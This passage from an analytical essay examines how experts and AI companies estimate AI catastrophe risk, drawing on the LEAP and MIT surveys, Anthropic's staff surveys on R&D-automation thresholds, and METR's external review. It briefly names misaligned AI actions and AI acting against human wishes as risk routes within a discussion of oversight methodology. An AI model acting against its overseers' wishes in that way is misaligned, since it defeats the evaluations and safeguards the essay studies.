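A different five-level question gives stronger evidence that experts can put small numbers in the worst category. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market page, quotes the wording from the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents assume that AI able to do every task will exist, and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely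 than bad, and 52% of these gave the worst category less than 5%. Under the model above, an answer below 5% is possible only if the even split has a weight of less than 25%. However, the survey asked different people a different question, with no detailed levels of harm to interpret.

Saeri and colleagues didn't vary the number of levels, so their data can't show whether it affects the answers. They considered adding a level between $10 billion and $100 billion to close a gap in the financial scale, but decided it would make the task harder without improving precision enough. The gap arose when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after the pilot test, having learned that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They caution that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%. This matters because MIT's *Prioritizing the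 risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

### The 2026 survey of major AI risks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about disasters of two sizes, which makes the effect of the threshold easier to see. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives results from the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public.

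The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The larger disaster was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and with rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' medians were:

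| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is true of the medians for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The public gave the smaller disaster half the probability that superforecasters did, but in the 2022 percentage survey, the public's median for AI extinction was five times the superforecasters'. From the smaller disaster to extinction, the public's median falls by a factor of about 18 and the superforecasters' by about 180. We would expect this pattern if the public has more trouble using the bottom of the percentage scale, but the evidence is only suggestive because the surveys were four years apart and used different end dates.

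### What counts as a catastrophe

For 2030, the MIT experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the LEAP experts' median was 1% even with rapid progress. But LEAP's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the MIT study's threshold of a million deaths. The MIT threshold also includes financial losses and harms such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths by 2030 produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%.

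When a threshold can be met by either deaths or financial losses, one can be much easier to reach than the other. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, so the MIT study's financial threshold of $100 billion is 100 times lower than its threshold for deaths. In the LEAP question, 50 deaths equal $500 million, so the threshold for deaths is 200 times lower than the financial one. An expert who thinks mainly about deaths is therefore answering a different question from one who thinks mainly about money.

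The answer also depends on whether respondents add up losses over time. The LEAP question specifies an event, whereas the MIT study asked about harm over five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the LEAP experts' median forecasts for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI are $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. If losses rise steadily between those years, the total from 2026 onwards will pass $100 billion in 2029. An expert in the MIT study who adds up such losses and attributes most of them to AI could count ordinary growth in cybercrime as a catastrophe, while one who imagines a single attack would not.

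Even a precise definition can exclude an event that many people would count. The LEAP survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the experts' median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

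### What counts as caused by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the LEAP survey describes the larger disaster as both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI". These phrases can mean different things. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 15%, made up of 5 percentage points for AI systems acting against human wishes, 5 for people using AI as a weapon and 5 for disasters in which AI plays no part. The risk from AI is then 10% if people's use of AI as a weapon counts, and 5% if it doesn't.

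Respondents' written reasons show that they disagreed about this. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as separate and substantial. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Evidence about how dangerous AI is would not resolve all of the disagreement about that share, because part of it is about what "caused" means.

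An expert in the MIT study asked whether harm meant all the harm involving AI (total harm) or only the difference from a world without it (uplift). The expert's example was a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But without the formula, the same patients might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Many deaths could therefore involve the formula even if replacing it would save few lives. A model of AI risk that adds uplift to a baseline will count some harm twice if experts have estimated total harm.

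### Conditions that people fill in for themselves

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they feared that specifics, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. If one expert pictures voluntary safety tests and another pictures strict licensing, their estimates can differ even if they agree about how well each policy would work.

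People can interpret longer descriptions differently too. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked which would best match the world at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could fully automate half of the freelance software jobs that take under eight hours. Some respondents thought AI had already reached that level, while a critic of the survey thought the scenario included far too much progress to be called slow.

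A conditional estimate is also easy to quote without its condition. The LEAP experts' median estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 applies only if progress is rapid. Their median for slow progress is 2%. Someone who accepts both medians and considers slow and rapid progress equally likely should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 6%. If they instead give rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%, they should put it at 2.8%.

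Dates can be conditional as well. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the smaller disaster would happen by 2035, if it happens at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the experts' medians imply a chance of about 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5). If it means at any time, the chance is higher, because the disaster could happen after 2050.

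## What should an AI organisation settle before it asks for risk estimates?

When an AI organisation asks people how dangerous a system is, it decides how to word the question, who answers, who can see the answers, how to combine them and what the result can change. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff at least twice to inform decisions about a system's risk, and the two surveys show how much these choices matter.

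### Two staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. One threshold concerns AI that could automate research and development (R&D), including research on AI itself. Anthropic used to check whether a model had crossed it with test tasks, but its recent models pass most of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

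The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low.

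METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The second survey, in April 2026, asked 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. In the system card published with the model's release, Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had after the first survey, but it did not hold such discussions. The company's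 Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it had not seemed close to replacing researchers in everyday use. Anthropic was less confident in this qualitative judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic describes the overall level of risk in words. In a pilot report for the company, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the risk that its models' misaligned actions (those that go against what people intended) would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for Opus 4.6. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusions with claims that certain kinds of misalignment are "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". By then, the overall level had risen to "low", and Anthropic kept it there for Claude Mythos 5.1.

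### What the estimate will decide

An estimate can inform a decision only if different answers would lead to different actions. Suppose that omitting precautions a model needs would be twenty times as bad as taking them. The precautions are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model needs them is above 5%. An answer of "below 50%" doesn't show whether the respondent's estimate is above or below 5%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

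The problem grows when an organisation asks the same question about one model after another. If each of four models has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, respondents can truthfully answer "unlikely" every time. Yet if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model crosses it is 87%.

The question also has to match the decision. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic's threshold has a second condition that covers dramatic acceleration. To help assess it, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold.

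Anthropic then had to convert the productivity gain into a change in the pace of progress. Because research also needs computing power, Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain less than doubles the pace, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, since 40 to the power 0.19 is about 2. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same survey answers would imply a factor of 2. The decision depends heavily on this exponent, which the survey didn't cover, so Anthropic would learn more from a distribution for it than from asking more people about their productivity.

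Enforcing a risk threshold may call for different estimates from choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds or rough indications of direction may be enough to rank safeguards. They also report that many current risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. An organisation that compares one of these lower bounds with a threshold could judge an AI model safe only because the analysts left out the main danger.

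Estimates also go out of date. Participants in the workshop behind that paper generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would each be a reason to update. If an organisation lists such triggers when it collects the estimates, it will find it harder to keep using a convenient old figure.

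### Who answers

Staff who build a model know it better than almost anyone, but they may want a low estimate of its danger because that can help get a release approved, and their pay, shares or reputation may depend on that release. Managers know less about the details and often have more at stake in the schedule.

The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official investigation's report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimates.

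This is one case, and people remember it because the managers were wrong. Feynman also collected the estimates in conversation, without a planned procedure. But the case shows that estimates within an organisation can differ by a factor of a thousand, and that the organisation can act on the lower one. An average for the whole workforce would have hidden the difference, so an organisation should report the answers of managers, builders and safety staff separately.

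The direction of the bias is harder to guess at an AI company, because a more capable model is more valuable commercially but also more likely to cross a safety threshold. Staff who are enthusiastic about their model may exaggerate what it can do, which makes the danger look greater. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it told Anthropic that it suspected the fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview had been too high. Its doubts about such self-reports come partly from its own 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the result still shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

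The survey on Opus 4.6 had features that could push answers the other way. Its title named the stricter safety level at stake, its introduction called it one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out, and the table with the key question concerned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought it appropriate to mention the purpose but recommended more neutral wording. Because staff estimates may be too low or too high, an organisation can't correct them with a fixed adjustment.

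Surveying more staff would give an AI organisation a better estimate of what its staff believe, but it would not average out the errors they share. Staff who use the same model on similar tasks and talk to one another will share many errors. Anthropic can reach far more than 16 or 18 staff, as it reports that 132 employees responded to another of its surveys, about how they use Claude. METR recommended a larger sample. It also recommended describing how long each respondent had used the model, because it was especially sceptical of predictions about models that people had barely tried.

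Outsiders have different information and interests from staff. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with enough understanding of AI development, and were unsure whether skilled generalist forecasters could make up for this shortage on very technical questions. An organisation could ask both staff and outsiders, and show the outsiders the same evidence. If their answers still differ, the difference may come from the staff's hands-on experience or from their incentives. To tell which, the organisation could give some of the outsiders several weeks with the model and see whether their estimates move towards the staff's.

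### Keeping first answers private

Anthropic could message five particular respondents directly only because someone knew who had given each answer. METR warned that employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but had received only summaries of the exchanges.

Even if the conversations are honest and nobody is pressured, following up only the alarming answers distorts the result, because it can lower the number of such answers but never raise it. Suppose that, after careful thought, 4 of 16 people would give a chance of at least 50%, and the other 12 would give less. Each person has a 25% chance of misreading the question and answering on the wrong side of 50%. On average, six people will give a high answer, three who mean it and three who don't. Following up those six corrects the three mistaken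 high answers. Nobody contacts the person who mistakenly gave a low answer, so the final count is three instead of four.

This also bears on Anthropic's expectation that a dialogue would have lowered the estimates for Mythos Preview. Estimates fell the previous time, but after a procedure that could hardly have raised them. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem elsewhere in the system card. It investigated early claims that the model had made major research contributions and found the contributions smaller than first thought, or different, but noted that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

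The remedy is to follow up with everyone, or with a random sample, and to publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. An outside facilitator can hold the list of names and pass on questions under code numbers, so that managers aren't told who said what. In a survey of 16 people, managers may still recognise someone by the reasons they give, so the facilitator should edit out identifying details.

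Feynman's memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, describes a simple way to record first estimates separately. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that engine failure would keep a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers amounted to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when pressed gave 1 in 100,000. If the manager had spoken first, the engineers might not have given their figures so freely.

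Keeping experts' names secret prevents anyone from checking their qualifications or interests. In its 1996 guidance on judgements about radioactive waste, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for experts who will let the public know what they said and will declare possible conflicts of interest. This openness suits independent specialists, whose reputation gives them a reason to be careful, better than it suits employees who disagree with their employer. In SaferAI's malware pilot, Murray and colleagues compromised by listing the participants who agreed to be named, with their employers, and publishing every estimate under a number.

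A private first answer also lets the organisation measure the effect of each later step. As earlier sections described, a base rate can move the centre of people's distributions without changing their spread, and seeing colleagues' answers can make people more certain without making them more accurate. If the organisation records distributions before showing the data, after showing it and after the discussion, it can see which step changed the result. Murray and colleagues split the experts into smaller groups for the discussion because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

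### The order of the questions

Some pilot participants felt pulled to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder, and reversing the task order for half the experts would not remove this effect. Suppose experts feel they should change their answer by an extra two percentage points at each of four steps, upward as the tasks get harder or downward as they get easier. Each group's first answer will be undistorted, but those who start with the easiest task will overstate the risk for the hardest by eight points, and those who start with the hardest will understate the risk for the easiest by eight. Averaging the two groups leaves the estimate for the easiest task four points too low and the estimate for the hardest four points too high, so AI progress would still seem to raise the risk by eight points more than the experts believe.

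Only each person's first answer is free of influence from earlier answers. An analyst can therefore start different people on different tasks and compare their first answers. Getting three first answers for each of five tasks takes fifteen experts, about twice as many as the pilot had. Experts on a smaller panel could do the tasks in random order, then see all their answers side by side and revise them. This would probably weaken the influence of earlier answers, though people may hesitate to change answers that rise steadily if the pattern looks reasonable.

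### A pooling rule and some questions with answers

An organisation that chooses how to combine the answers after seeing them also chooses the result. Of the 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview, four gave a probability of 50% for the three-month question and one thought the model was already good enough. Suppose that person had said 95% and the other thirteen had said 2%. The average would be 18% and the median 2%. If stricter safeguards apply above 10%, only the average would trigger them.

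Neither rule is always right (see the section on pooling), but an organisation can choose one before it sees any answers. It should also decide in advance how to handle missing answers, misread questions and late changes, since a single unclear reply caused one of METR's main objections. If the rule is written down first, people who expect to dislike the result will raise their objections to the method before they know the result.

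Short-term questions can show whether respondents' estimates are reliable. Anthropic has an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. The company believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Scores do not always rise from one model to the next, so predicting them takes some judgement. Staff could give a 90% interval for the next model's score before each test and, over a series of such questions, learn how often their intervals contain the actual score.

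Employees can make good forecasts about their own company. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, where employees bet on outcomes that mattered to the business. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the firms' experts. Google's markets were too optimistic, but the errors generally shrank over time, and experienced traders tended to bet against these errors.

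Employees would soon see the outcomes of all these bets, which gave them a reason to be honest and a chance to learn, but a bet on whether a model will cause a catastrophe provides neither. Staff can also influence some outcomes, such as by training a model on tasks like those in CoBench, so whoever sets the questions should prefer outcomes that respondents don't control.

### Reviewers and their independence

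Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the workshop differed on details but proposed a division of labour. Some thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models, because they have the information, and that outside evaluators should then test, challenge or extend those models. The same outside organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. One suggestion in the paper is to assign evaluators to developers at random, so that an evaluator can't win work by being lenient.

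METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows how useful an outside reviewer can be. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It reached its own conclusion with the help of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. METR therefore judged whether the conclusion was true separately from whether the survey supported it, a distinction that a company's own report can easily miss.

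The review was not fully independent. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information and gave it a general right to veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. Even an unused veto matters, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid one, and readers can't see reviews that were never published.

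Review is also optional. Bowman and colleagues' pilot report was published with an internal review and one from METR. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but did not. Before collecting any estimates, an organisation could remove this discretion by naming the reviewer and promising to publish the review.

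### What the rules require

Current rules give developers little guidance on how to assess risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it are expected to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Under the Code, developers can express an estimate as a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a qualitative score, so a rating of "low" can be enough.

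According to the same paper, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit also leave most of the methods unspecified. A developer could meet such requirements by surveying 16 people with a questionnaire whose lowest option is "below 50%".

Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, drawing on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Regulators would require developers to model specified scenarios, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits on tolerable risk before allowing a release. How much risk to tolerate is a political choice that can't be settled by elicitation. But if regulators stated the limit as a probability, developers would at least have to produce a comparable figure.

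Legal liability may discourage honest answers. If a company records that some of its experts see a serious danger, and harm follows, the record could be used against it in court. Some workshop participants therefore suggested protecting those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have a solution. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for a danger by reporting it.

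### Information or false precision?

Touzet and colleagues argue that companies can't properly weigh risks, costs and benefits using scenarios without estimates. A company can also compare a number with a limit, with last year's number and eventually with outcomes. If it describes a risk only in words, it can keep calling the risk "low" even as its estimate triples.

A verbal rating can also obscure whether the centre of a distribution has changed or only its spread. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's claims about misalignment in August implied a "very low" risk, which the company raised to "low" because it had become less certain. This can be good reasoning, because more uncertainty can raise the average risk even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose a company's best guess is 0.1%, and it thinks the right figure could be three times higher or lower. If its uncertainty is lognormal,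 with that range as the 90% interval, the average is about 0.12%. If the range widens to a factor of ten either way, the average more than doubles, to 0.27%. A reader who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the company found new evidence of danger or just became less certain, and the two call for different responses.

One argument against publishing numbers is that people give them more weight than they deserve. Small changes in weak assumptions can greatly alter the result of a detailed risk model, yet a figure such as 0.27% looks like a measurement, and others will quote it without its range or conditions. A numerical limit also gives a developer a reason to nudge an estimate from just above the limit to just below it. Some knowledge is also hard to put into numbers. Anthropic considers its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement well informed, but says the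 basis for that judgement is hard to explain to others.

But leaving out the number doesn't make that judgement more reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, usually well. He asks what higher result in its biological tests would have changed the decision. If a company can't answer that in advance, outsiders can't tell whether its judgement was careful or just convenient.

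The same commentary shows why a distribution is more useful than a word or a single number. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. One of Anthropic's tests for its threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. If METR's estimate measures the same quantity and has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.9 and a 95% quantile of 3, there is a 43% chance that the true factor is above 2, even though the single figure of 1.9 is below it. Mowshowitz objected to the decision that the latest model had not crossed the threshold. Whether he is right depends partly on how sure the company must be before it acts, and describing the result as "below 2" or "low" does not settle that.

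Publishing a range with the exact question and the answers behind it addresses most of the worry about false precision, because readers can see how imprecise the estimate is. It doesn't help if everyone has left out the same danger, and some details could be useful to attackers. Jackson and colleagues report support for sharing general findings widely but giving detailed scenarios or values only to trusted technical bodies. A staff survey about replacing researchers contains little that an attacker could use, so a company could safely publish its full wording, the number of people asked, and every answer from before and after the follow-up.
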